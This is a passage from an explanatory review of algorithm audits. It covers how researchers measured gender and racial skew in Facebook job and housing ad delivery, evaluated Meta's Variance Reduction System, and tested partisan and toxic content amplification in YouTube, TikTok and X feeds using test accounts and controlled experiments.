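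Auditors can rule out several explanations for a skewed audience by buying the ads themselves. Each time Facebook can show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. The winner depends on the advertiser's bid, the predicted chance that the user will click or take some other action, and the ad's estimated quality. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) explains that an ad's audience therefore reflects both the advertiser's targeting and the platform's predictions. If more men than women see an ad, any part of this process may be the cause, and auditors need a separate control for each possible cause.

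| Possible cause of a skewed audience | How an auditor can isolate it |
|---|---|
| The advertiser's targeting | Buy the ads and target the same balanced audience with each |
| Competing bids, or who happens to be online | Run the ads at the same time with the same budget |
| Users' reactions to a picture | Use a picture that software can read but people cannot see |
| Differences in qualifications | Advertise two jobs with the same requirements |
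| The goal the advertiser selected | Run the same ad with different goals |

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) developed the basic method in *Discrimination through optimization*, spending over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. Facebook lets advertisers build an audience by uploading a list of people, which it matches to accounts. For many tests, the researchers began by uploading randomly generated phone numbers.

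Measuring race took more work, because Facebook reports an ad's audience by gender and region but not by race. Ali and colleagues used North Carolina voter records, which state each voter's race, to build ad audiences of White voters from some regions and Black voters from others, so a viewer's region indicated their race. They ran every housing ad a second time with the regions swapped, so that a local interest in luxury rentals wouldn't be mistaken for a racial difference.

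They then ran several ads at the same time with the same audience, budget and goal, varying only the content. They learned from Facebook's reports how many people in each group had seen each ad.

Budgets had to be kept equal because budget alone changed the audience's gender mix. When an identical ad ran with daily budgets from $1 to $50, the audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest. This is probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women, so an advertiser with a small budget loses those auctions. A small employer could therefore reach mostly men even if the algorithm's predictions played no part.

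When the budget was fixed, an ad's picture had the largest effect on the gender mix of its audience. With no text and a blank image, a bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was 48% male, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was 40% male. With their pictures added, the bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% male and the cosmetics ad's was over 90% female.

Ali and colleagues tested whether users had caused this by clicking on the pictures they liked. They made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square while the image data remained in the file. When the ads targeted all US users, the invisible masculine pictures still reached an audience that was about 60% male, and the invisible feminine ones an audience that was about 45% male. People couldn't have reacted to the hidden pictures, so Facebook must have classified the images automatically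 and used the result to choose the audience. The experiment doesn't rule out the influence of past behaviour, though, because the classifier may well have learned its associations from earlier users' clicks.

Ali and colleagues advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different photographs. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% White, while ads for janitors reached an audience that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most skewed cases, the audience was 85% women for a supermarket cashier ad and 75% Black for a taxi driver ad. All the job ads competed for the same people at the same time, so rival bids cannot explain the differences. Audiences for housing ads ranged from 51% to over 72% Black, with little difference by gender.

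An ad-delivery audit measures how an ad's content changes the audience it reaches, whereas AdFisher measured how a user's declared gender changes the ads that user receives. The audit does not randomize users or their traits. The significance tests treat each person reached as an independent observation, even though the platform selected all of them for the same campaign. Repeating each job ad with five photographs somewhat reduces the risk that a single unusual campaign distorts the results.

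### Two employers, one kind of job

A platform could still defend these results. More men than women have experience in logging, so an algorithm that shows lumber jobs to experienced people will show them mostly to men. Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination, allows employers to select workers based on qualifications that a job really requires.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this defence with pairs of real vacancies that had similar requirements but came from employers or industries with different proportions of women. For example, Domino's and Instacart both wanted delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while over half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales associates at a car dealer and a jeweller. Since anyone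 qualified for one job in a pair should be about equally qualified for the other, an algorithm that considers only qualifications should show both ads to the same proportion of women, even if that proportion isn't half.

They ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, using three audiences per platform. On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant gender skew in the same direction as the existing workforce: women saw relatively more of the Instacart, Netflix and jeweller's ads. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant skew and the other was barely significant. With nine tests, one such result could easily be due to chance.

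The LinkedIn finding is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it may appear. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so Imana and colleagues inferred it from the viewers' county, which LinkedIn withheld for 31% to 44% of ad views. In one audience, they could assign a gender to 474 views of the Domino's ad and 426 of the Instacart ad. Even if all those views were independent, a test of that size would reliably detect only gaps of about nine percentage points or more. However, the gaps measured in that audience do not suggest a consistent bias. The ads for drivers had a five-point gap in the expected direction, the ads for sales associates had a six-point gap in the opposite direction, and the ads for engineers had almost none.

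The advertiser's goal explained part of Facebook's skew. In the main experiment, the auditors asked Facebook to find people likely to act on the ad, as an employer who wants applications probably would. When they instead asked it to show the ad to as many people as possible, the gaps shrank, but seven of the nine remained significant.

Pairing jobs rules out differences in qualifications as an explanation, but not differences in preferences. Women may be more interested in delivering groceries than pizza, and Facebook's algorithm may have predicted this correctly. An outsider can't distinguish an accurate prediction of interest from a stereotype in the training data, because both lead the algorithm to show the ads to the same people. Whether the difference matters legally is also unsettled. Imana and colleagues note that Title VII may not apply to ad platforms, and that Section 230 may protect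 them from liability for advertisers' content.

None of these audits demonstrates intent. An algorithm that maximizes clicks can reproduce the gender balance of an existing workforce even if nobody at the company wanted or knew about that outcome. An investigator would need internal documents or testimony to establish intent.

### Meta's settlement and its effects

Regulators can avoid the question of intent by setting a goal for the outcome. At first, they and civil rights groups focused on how advertisers targeted ads. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica showed that Facebook let advertisers exclude users with particular "ethnic affinities" from housing ads. Under a settlement in 2019, Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postcode. This change did not address skew that arises after an advertiser has chosen a neutral audience.

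A 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice required Meta, Facebook's parent company, to change how it delivers housing ads by building a Variance Reduction System. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe how the system works and report the first fully independent test of it.

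The system compares two proportions for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ads, from any advertiser, that people in the targeted audience saw on Meta in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the views of this particular ad. "Variance", which here does not have its usual statistical meaning, is half the sum of the absolute gaps:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

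If men and women each account for 50% of eligible views but the ad's views are 40% male and 60% female, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%, which is the proportion of views that Meta would have to move from women to men to match the 50/50 split. While the ad runs, the system repeatedly measures the variance and raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users to reduce it. Meta uses the gender that users report and estimates their race from surname and postcode.

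The settlement requires a variance of no more than 10% by gender in 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, and by estimated race in 81% of them. An outside reviewer, whom Meta pays and the Department of Justice must approve, checks the calculations every four months. The reviewer runs no test ads and works from totals that Meta supplies, so it has little way to check whether those totals are right.

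Imana and colleagues identify three weaknesses in these terms. First, the rules count views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced. Second, Meta can choose which ads fall outside the target. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of views. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the 81% requirement while leaving most views uncorrected. Third, Meta can close a gap by showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more people in the other.

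Declaring an ad to be a housing ad turns the system on, so to test it from outside, they bought each ad twice and declared only one copy as housing. Leaving a real housing ad undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, so they used ads for other things, including a hair product, golf, universities and insurance. The two copies ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20 each, and were shown to separate audiences so they wouldn't bid against each other. Six ads, each run three times for race and three times for gender, made 36 pairs.

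The housing label clearly reduced the variance by race, which exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs without the label but was below 10% in all 18 with it, and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender needed less correction, since it was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads.

These figures somewhat overstate how closely the system meets its target. Outsiders cannot see Meta's eligible ratio, so Imana and colleagues estimated it as the average delivery ratio of the ads with the housing label. Ads measured against their own average will tend to look close to the target. The comparison shows that the label makes very different ads reach similar audiences, but not that Meta is aiming at the right mix. The raw proportions do not depend on this estimate. Black users accounted for 60–65% of views of the hair-product ad without a label and 43–44% with the housing label.

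Labelling the same ad as a job or credit ad had much less effect. Black users still accounted for 55–60% of its views, and the variance stayed above 10%. This comparison used one ad and three audiences, so it cannot show how Meta delivers job ads in general. But the settlement sets no targets for job or credit ads, and the results suggest that Meta's voluntary extension to them is weaker than the system it runs under the settlement.

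The correction also disadvantages advertisers and users. With the housing label, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same money, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people in a given group rose by 12%. For the hair-product ad, both groups lost viewers in four of six comparisons, so some of the improvement in balance came from showing the ad to fewer people.

This loss is avoidable. Imana and colleagues also divided the $20 equally among four separate campaigns, for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In the large majority of 36 further comparisons, the divided budget reached more people in each group than a single campaign with Meta's system, and at a lower cost per person. Most advertisers couldn't do this themselves because they don't know the race of the people they target, but Meta could do it for them with the estimates it already makes.

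## Do recommendation feeds favour one political side or more hostile content?

An auditor who buys an ad controls its content and can see who receives it. In a social media feed, other people supply the content, so the auditor varies what an account has watched, or who its user seems to be, and records what the platform recommends next.

In an early test, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation System for Ideologically Congenial, Extreme, and Problematic Recommendations*, ran 100,000 test accounts on YouTube. Each account watched videos with a particular political slant and then followed YouTube's recommendations. The recommended videos tended to match the account's politics, and for right-leaning accounts the match grew closer as they followed more recommendations. The videos did not become meaningfully more extreme along the way. Two newer audits,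 of TikTok and X, took place around the November 2024 US presidential election.

### TikTok before the 2024 election

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, studied TikTok's For You feed, where the platform picks nearly every video. Each week from 30 April to early November 2024, they set up 21 new accounts, each on its own phone, with users aged 22 to 24. The phones appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia, chosen as a Democratic, a Republican and a contested state. In each state, three accounts a week watched up to 400 videos from Democratic-aligned channels, and three watched up to 400 from Republican-aligned ones. This stage is known as conditioning or seeding, and three more accounts, all in Georgia, skipped it. The seeded accounts paused for 24 hours, and then all the accounts scrolled through ten videos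 an hour in their feeds for the rest of the week, watching each for up to ten seconds. The researchers reset every phone before the next week's run.

The researchers attempted 567 of these week-long runs and kept 323. Some runs failed because TikTok suspended accounts or because the Texas phones lost their internet connection for weeks in the summer. The plan they registered before the analysis required at least 500 videos per run, but they lowered this to 150 because accounts watched fewer videos than expected. They also matched Democratic-seeded and Republican-seeded accounts within each state and week and dropped both if either failed. This left 136 Democratic, 135 Republican and 52 unseeded runs, with 284,093 recommended videos. Because the two parties' runs come from the same weeks, changes in the news cannot explain a difference between them.

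Three language models labelled the videos from their transcripts, which were available for about a quarter of the recommendations. A video counted as Republican-aligned if it supported Republicans or attacked Democrats, and as Democratic-aligned if it did the reverse. In a check on 500 transcripts, the models' majority label for a video's stance matched the human majority label 96% of the time.

Republican-seeded accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic-seeded accounts did (the detailed results give 11.8%). Democratic-seeded accounts received about 7.5% more content favouring the other side. These figures are almost certainly percentage points. An earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), gives the shares from which the following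 table is calculated:

| State and seeding | Political videos, as a share of all labelled videos | Share of political videos favouring the account's side | Share of political videos favouring the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, Democratic | 32.0% | 39.7% | 17.3% |
| Georgia, Republican | 29.1% | 58.7% | 7.7% |
| New York, Democratic | 26.5% | 37.0% | 16.4% |
| New York, Republican | 21.7% | 51.6% | 9.1% |
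| Texas, Democratic | 28.1% | 34.2% | 18.4% |
| Texas, Republican | 24.9% | 57.4% | 7.7% |

In relative terms, the Republican-seeded accounts in Georgia saw 48% more content favouring their own side than the Democratic-seeded accounts did, and the Democratic-seeded accounts saw more than twice as much content favouring the other side as the Republican-seeded accounts did. Both differences are far larger than the headline figures of 11.5% and 7.5%. The gaps in percentage points are closer to those figures, but most are still larger, probably because the table pools all videos while the headline figures average over weeks.

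The headline figures also fit the study's overall measure of skew. Each account's score is the Republican-aligned share of its political videos minus the Democratic-aligned share. If TikTok treated the two sides alike, the average scores of the two seeded groups would be equal and opposite, and would add up to zero. They added up to 0.204, or 20.4 points, which is close to the 19.3 points from adding the headline figures of 11.8 and 7.5.

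The skew is smaller as a share of all labelled videos, because Republican-seeded accounts saw less political content overall in every state. By this measure, content favouring the account's own side was 1.4 percentage points higher for Republican-seeded accounts in New York, 4.4 in Georgia and 4.7 in Texas. Someone scrolling the feed would notice the skew much less than the headline figures suggest.

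Attacks on Democrats accounted for most of the opposing content. They made up 14.2% of the political videos that Democratic-seeded accounts saw, while attacks on Republicans made up 5.8% of those that Republican-seeded accounts saw. Support for the other party was about equally rare in both groups, at 2.9% and 2.3%. The share of opposing videos also varied by subject. Of the partisan videos on foreign policy that Democratic-seeded accounts saw, 59% favoured Republicans. For Republican-seeded accounts, the opposing share was highest on abortion, at 25%.

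Both groups' feeds became more one-sided as the election approached. In Georgia, the average score of Republican-seeded accounts rose from 0.23 in May to 0.44 in October, while the average for Democratic-seeded accounts fell from −0.07 to −0.28. The seed channels hardly changed, but the accounts watched each channel's most recent videos, and those videos may have become more partisan.

Ibrahim and colleagues also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report that their feeds had shifted towards their own side. This fits the audit's findings but adds little support for them, because the questions covered the year from March 2024, which included Donald Trump's election victory.

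### Popularity as a rival explanation

TikTok might recommend more Republican-aligned videos because they are more popular. To test this, the researchers built 48 models of a feed that depends only on public measures of engagement. They built three models for each of 16 measures, including a video's likes, its comments per recommendation and its channel's follower count. Two of the three models for each measure favoured recent videos.

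For a given week, a model draws at random from all the videos that the test accounts had seen up to then, giving better odds to videos with more likes, for example. The researchers repeated each draw 100 times and calculated the skew of the resulting feeds. The results ranged from −0.08 to +0.04, and most leaned slightly Democratic. The observed skew of 0.204 was far outside that range.

This is good evidence that the feed does not simply promote whatever has the most likes, views or followers. It does not rule out a difference in supply, because the models draw only from videos that TikTok had already recommended to the test accounts. They therefore cannot show how many Republican-aligned and Democratic-aligned videos were available on the platform.

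TikTok also has information that outsiders lack, such as how long people watch each video. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated that for a hidden measure to produce the observed skew, Republican-aligned videos would need a lead on it at least 9.4 times their lead on a combined score of likes, plays, shares and comments. This is weaker evidence against a hidden measure than it sounds, because their lead on the combined score was tiny.

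The skew may also arise because Democrats engage with Republican videos more than Republicans do with Democratic ones, and TikTok recommends videos accordingly. The researchers checked this in a sample of comments. About 13% of the comments on Democratic-aligned videos took the Republican side, while 9% of those on Republican-aligned videos took the Democratic side. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one this explanation requires.

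### Unequal seeds and unknown intent

The comparison between parties assumes that the two kinds of seeding were equally strong. Random assignment cannot guarantee this, because it only determines which accounts watch the Republican videos and which watch the Democratic ones. The two sets of videos may still differ in more than their politics, just as the names on Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés might have conveyed class as well as race.

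Ibrahim and colleagues started with 54 channels and paired Democratic and Republican ones that had similar numbers of followers and likes. But eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. If TikTok groups users by the type of creator they watch, fans of independent creators might receive more partisan videos whatever their party. The Republican channels also attacked the other side somewhat more often, though not significantly. However, Republican-seeded accounts watched fewer seed videos, about 310 to 320 on average against 340 to 380, because some Republican channels had not posted enough. This probably weakened their seeding, and the researchers adjusted for it.

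The unseeded accounts watched none of these channels, so unequal seeds can't explain any lean in their feeds. Of the political videos they received, 24% favoured Republicans and 7% favoured Democrats. This is weak evidence, though, because the accounts were all in Georgia and less than 4% of their videos were political.

Even if the skew is entirely real, it does not show that anyone intended it. It could come from a rule that favours Republicans, a neutral rule that promotes whatever people watch longest, or a larger supply of attacks on Democrats. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* could not determine whether the skew was deliberate or a side effect of how the system responds to available content. The paper also notes that the same researchers' 2023 audit of YouTube found a left-leaning skew. If a skew were proof of intent, the two audits would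 show that the companies deliberately favoured opposite sides.

### Two feeds on X

Ibrahim and colleagues compared accounts with one another, so they measured a skew between parties. They did not measure amplification, which is how much more often a kind of content appears in an algorithmic feed than in a stated baseline. Amplification can be measured on X because it offers two feeds. The For You feed shows posts that an algorithm selects and ranks, while the Following feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first.

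Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on both of X's feeds. At the start, GPT-4o chose whom each account would follow from X's page of suggested accounts, based on the account's persona. Each account then had eight ten-minute sessions a day, four on each feed, at random times. For each post, the model decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Together, the accounts saw over 200,000 posts, or roughly 180 each.

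For each kind of content, the researchers averaged the daily shares within each account and then across accounts, and calculated:

amplification = (share in For You ÷ share in Following − 1) × 100%

Twitter's own feed experiment used a similar ratio, but each user had only one feed. In the newer audit, every account used both feeds, so differences between accounts cannot distort the comparison. In the table below, the For You shares are calculated from the other two columns, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

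| Kind of post | Share in Following | Share in For You | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% (9.1 to 19.8) |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% (15.8 to 31.9) |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% (−14.6 to 2.1) |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% (14.4 to 69.7) |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% (23.7 to 41.6) |
| From authors with many followers | 64.5% | 66.7% | +3.4% (−6.1 to 16.7) |

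A post counts as toxic if a standard classifier scored it above 0.5 for abusive language, and as polarizing if it sets social or political groups against each other in moral terms, for example by blaming one for harming another. X's algorithm amplified both kinds significantly. It also amplified right-leaning posts, while the small decrease in left-leaning ones could be due to chance.

A ratio makes changes in rare content look large. Toxic posts have the highest amplification in the table, but their share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 5.4 points for political posts.

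Right-leaning posts were already more than twice as common as left-leaning ones in the baseline, the chronological Following feed. That feed was not neutral, because the accounts had picked whom to follow from X's own suggestions. The For You feed also includes posts by people the user doesn't follow, so the amplification figures reflect the whole effect of switching feeds, and the ranking of posts is only part of it. Using both feeds may also have made them more alike, for instance when an account followed an author it had found in For You. In that case the true amplification would be larger than measured.

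#### Left-leaning and right-leaning users

The averages conceal large differences between personas with different politics:

| Kind of post | Amplification for left-leaning personas | Amplification for right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|
| Political | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Toxic | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
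| Polarizing | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| From authors with many followers | −11.0% | +38.4% |

X's algorithm amplified right-leaning posts about equally for left-leaning and right-leaning users. It reduced left-leaning posts for right-leaning users but did not amplify them for left-leaning users, so it was not giving both groups more of what they agreed with. Toxic posts became much more common only in the feeds of left-leaning users.

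These differences cannot be attributed to ideology alone, because the audit did not randomly assign ideology to otherwise identical personas. Its eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas also differed in age, race, education and home state. The researchers calculated the confidence intervals by resampling whole personas, which is appropriate because accounts with the same persona behave alike, but intervals from six or eight personas are rough.

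The way GPT-4o played the personas may also have affected this result. X could infer a persona's politics only from the account's activity, and GPT-4o selected what a "progressive" or a "committed conservative" would like or follow. If it made left-leaning personas open angry arguments more often than real left-leaning users would, X may have responded by showing them more. Experiments with real X users avoid this problem, but researchers lose control over how people behave.

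### Changing who the user seems to be

How accurately GPT-4o played the personas matters less in the comparisons where Morosini and colleagues randomized the displayed age, gender or location. If it played a persona inaccurately, it did so in all four groups, and an error that is constant across groups cancels out when they are compared.

The outcome was lift, the share of a kind of post in For You minus its share in Following, in percentage points. No average effect was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The two closest to significance were a 0.8-point rise in the lift of toxic posts when the displayed age was older and a 1.6-point fall in the lift of polarizing posts when the location was more urban.

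These null results don't rule out effects large enough to matter. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of an older age on the share of right-leaning posts runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points. Switching from Following to For You raised that share by about 3.5 points, so age could change that increase by more than half without the audit detecting it.

The researchers also estimated the effects separately for each persona. With 14 personas, three signals and six outcomes, this gave 252 estimates. Chance alone would make about 13 significant at the 5% level, but 26 were. Left-leaning posts showed the most variation, with 7 significant effects out of 42, compared with about two expected by chance.

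The count of 26 is only suggestive, because the estimates are not independent. Within each persona, all three signals are compared with the same 20 baseline accounts, and some outcomes overlap, since every right-leaning post is also political. The joint tests are stronger evidence. For each of the six outcomes, the researchers tested the hypothesis that all 42 effects were zero and rejected it, with p-values ranging from below 0.001 to 0.022. All six results remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

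Such a test shows only that some of the effects are not zero. The near-zero averages suggest that effects in opposite directions cancel out, but 20 accounts per group are too few to identify reliably which personas X treats differently or in which direction. Morosini and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

### How quickly a feed adapts

Behaviour has a much clearer effect than profile details. In *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026), researchers gave test accounts different interests and let them engage with the For You feed. TikTok strongly amplified content that matched each account's interests, and most of the increase typically came within the first 200 videos. The speed and strength of the amplification varied by interest. Feeds that concentrated more on an account's interests contained fewer different hashtags, though this is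 partly true by definition, since a feed full of football videos has less room for anything else.

If 200 videos are enough, the several hundred seed videos in Ibrahim and colleagues' election audit probably let TikTok identify each account's interests clearly. After seeding, however, the accounts watched every video they were shown and expressed no further preference. Political content jumped after the seeding and then declined, but stayed well above the level in unseeded accounts. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) instead uses a program to predict whether each video would interest the user, and the account reacts accordingly for an hour a day over 15 days. These reactions keep reinforcing the account's interests, as a real user's would. The election audit may therefore understate how partisan a feed becomes for someone who keeps engaging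 with politics.

The effects of age, gender and location on X could be different for an established account. The accounts tested were new and saw only about 180 posts each, across two feeds over 24 days. X may rely more on a profile when it has little data on a user's behaviour, or it may need a longer history before it personalizes much at all.

### Where the audits agree

All these audits found that platforms respond to what an account does. YouTube and TikTok both showed partisan accounts more content from their own side, and TikTok quickly picked up other interests too. But around the 2024 election, both TikTok and X gave right-leaning content an advantage that the users' own politics did not explain. Two platforms in one election year are not enough to establish a general rule, especially since the same team had earlier found the opposite lean on YouTube. The TikTok figures compare accounts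 seeded for different parties, while the X figures compare two feeds on the same account, so they don't show which platform leans further.

The evidence that algorithms favour hostile content comes mainly from X, where the same accounts saw more toxic and polarizing posts in For You than in Following. On TikTok, both Democratic-seeded and Republican-seeded accounts saw more attacks on the other party than support for their own. But 71% of the 4,379 different partisan videos that Ibrahim and colleagues identified were attacks, so a feed that picked from them at random would have shown mostly attacks too. Without a baseline, the audit cannot show how much of the pattern comes from TikTok's algorithm and how much from the videos people choose to make.

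## Do test accounts see what real users see?

The election audits of TikTok and X used accounts that were at most a few weeks old and had no human user. Real users often have years of history and follow people they know. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), a proposal for putting the DSA into practice, contains the standard objection to such audits, which is that even well-trained test accounts differ from real ones because auditors have to make assumptions about how users behave.

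The objection concerns external validity, which is whether a result holds beyond the accounts in the experiment. It doesn't touch internal validity, which is whether the effect on those accounts is real. Let Δ_π be the effect of a signal on an account that behaves in a certain way, π, and let w_π be the share of real users who behave that way. The average effect on real users is then:

average effect = Σ w_π Δ_π

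Random assignment lets the auditor estimate Δ_π for the behaviours they programmed, but it gives no information about w_π or about behaviours they left out. Suppose that in the invented audit, an older displayed age raises the share of political posts by four points for accounts that like every political post, and has no effect for anyone else. If one user in 20 likes every political post, the average effect is 0.2 points. An audit that ran only accounts of this kind would correctly estimate the effect for them, but would overstate the average effect for older users by a factor of 20.

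How closely test accounts must match real users depends on the claim. If a law forbids platforms from showing minors a certain kind of advertising, a reliable finding for one plausible kind of account is enough to show a problem. A claim about what voters saw before an election also requires weighting the accounts to match the voters.

### Replaying real viewing histories

Auditors can copy real users' behaviour instead of inventing it. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used the browsing records of 87,988 Americans whose desktop computers the research company Nielsen tracked from October 2021 to December 2022. For the main experiment, the researchers picked 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each. Of these, 32 came from people who had watched almost only centrist channels, and the other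 93 contained varying amounts of far-right content. Far-right histories like these made up only about 1% of the full sample, so a random draw would have included very few.

For each history, four accounts watched the person's first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three, the "counterfactual bots", followed YouTube's recommendations instead. One always watched the top sidebar video, one watched a random sidebar video, and one watched a random homepage video. The researchers ran each comparison two or three times on average and scored the videos by the political leaning of their channels.

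On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that replayed the person's own choices. The gap was small for centrist histories and grew with the amount of far-right content in the first 60 videos. In the researchers' regression, the baseline gap was 0.016 for random sidebar videos, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where the standard deviation between videos is 0.08. The gap did not change as the accounts watched more videos. Another experiment with far-left histories gave similar results.

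This is compatible with Haroon and colleagues' finding that YouTube recommended right-leaning videos to right-leaning accounts. Those videos can match a user's politics and still be milder than what the user would have picked. An audit without the replaying account records only the recommendations, so it can't compare them with what the user would have picked.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that users' preferences mostly determine what they watch. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that following recommendations blindly leads to milder content than real use does. It doesn't show what the people in the panel would have watched without a recommender. YouTube was making recommendations to them when they chose the videos in the replayed histories, and they may have clicked on many of those recommendations. Real users also choose among recommendations, so someone who always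 picks the most partisan of 30 sidebar videos can watch mostly partisan videos even if the sidebar is moderate on average.

A second experiment addresses the complaint that test accounts are too new. Accounts replayed either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history, then switched to a centrist person's history. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar recommendations were as moderate as a centrist user's for both history lengths. The homepage adapted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch. A short history may therefore be enough to audit the sidebar, but auditing the homepage requires older accounts.

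The test accounts still differed somewhat from the real users they were modeled on. They compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the panel did not cover phones. The results also apply only to YouTube since 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content.

### How an audit's settings change its answer

Some audits have found that YouTube steers users towards niche and extreme videos, while others have found that it steers them towards popular ones. Chandio and colleagues tested whether the auditors' choices could produce these contradictory findings. Their accounts watched 32 training videos, either obscure or popular, then one starting video, and then followed recommendations ten steps deep. The table shows how much changing a setting altered the average view count of the recommended videos, beyond the variation between identical accounts.

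| Setting that differed | Effect on average views, in millions (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Starting video, after popular training videos | 1.5 (0.7 to 2.3) |
| Starting video, after obscure training videos | 2.9 (2.7 to 3.1) |
| All 32 training videos, with a popular starting video | 0.8 (0.3 to 1.3) |
| All 32 training videos, with an obscure starting video | 1.8 (1.5 to 2.2) |
| First step or tenth step | 5.9 (5.0 to 6.7) |
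| Logged in or identified only by cookies | 0.1 (−0.9 to 1.0) |
| Watching half or a quarter of each training video | −1.0 (−3.5 to 1.5) |

The single starting video affected recommendations more than the 32 videos before it, but depth had the largest effect. Recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth, so two auditors could disagree about whether YouTube promotes popular videos simply because one stopped earlier.

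Chandio and colleagues tell auditors they can save money by using cookies instead of accounts and by watching only part of each video. The evidence for this is weak, because they compared just four sets of recommendations with four others, and the confidence interval for watch time includes effects larger than that of changing the starting video. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in their own tests that logged-out browsing behaved differently from logged-in browsing, and they used logged-in accounts throughout.

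*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that watching a video for longer had the strongest influence on later recommendations, whereas the studies it tried to repeat had found that following a creator did. The researchers used the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to request the data TikTok held on their test accounts. The records matched the accounts' viewing almost exactly, but for most accounts they contained no likes or follows. Likes and follows that ordinary users made on TikTok's website were also missing, while those made in the app appeared. These gaps may explain why the findings differed. An auditor who compares "liking" and "non-liking" accounts on the website may be comparing accounts that are identical in the data the algorithm uses. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) studied the app's feed controls instead, using copies of test accounts that shared the same initial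 run.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, tested how far unrealistic settings distort an audit's results by using a simulated version of Twitter, where the right answer was known. The simulation ranked posts by the predicted chance of a like or retweet. They trained the predictions on data from volunteers and generated feeds for 6,363 real French accounts. With realistic numbers of followed accounts, the median post was 47 minutes old in the chronological feed and 4.5 hours old in the ranked feed. For users who followed only 10 to 100 accounts, the figures were 2.8 and 4.8 hours, so an audit with such accounts would understate the difference between the feeds. Sessions that are too short can instead overstate the effect of ranking, which reduced the variety of authors by 30% at realistic session lengths but by 40% in the first ten posts.

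Test accounts can differ from real users in how many accounts they follow and how many posts they are shown. About three quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150 accounts, while one earlier audit used test accounts that followed fewer than 60. Morosini and colleagues' test accounts on X were each shown about 180 posts, equal to about six sessions at the volunteers' median of 30 posts.

The mix of users also affects the result. In a simulation by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, ranking by engagement showed posts by far-right members of the French parliament 70% more often than the chronological feed did, across all simulated users. Among far-left users, however, it showed posts by Communist members 42% more often and posts by the centrist LREM party 31% less often. An auditor with only the overall figure might conclude that the algorithm favoured the right, although it had no political rule.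 The simulation leaves out how a feed adapts to past reactions, so its percentages don't carry over to the real platform.

### An experiment on 4,965 users of X

None of these refinements can show how a feed affects the people who read it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this question, run in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. The researchers recruited active American X users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each of them to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and paid them to keep to that feed for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

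Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The design therefore contains two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 (not significant) |
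| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 (not significant) |
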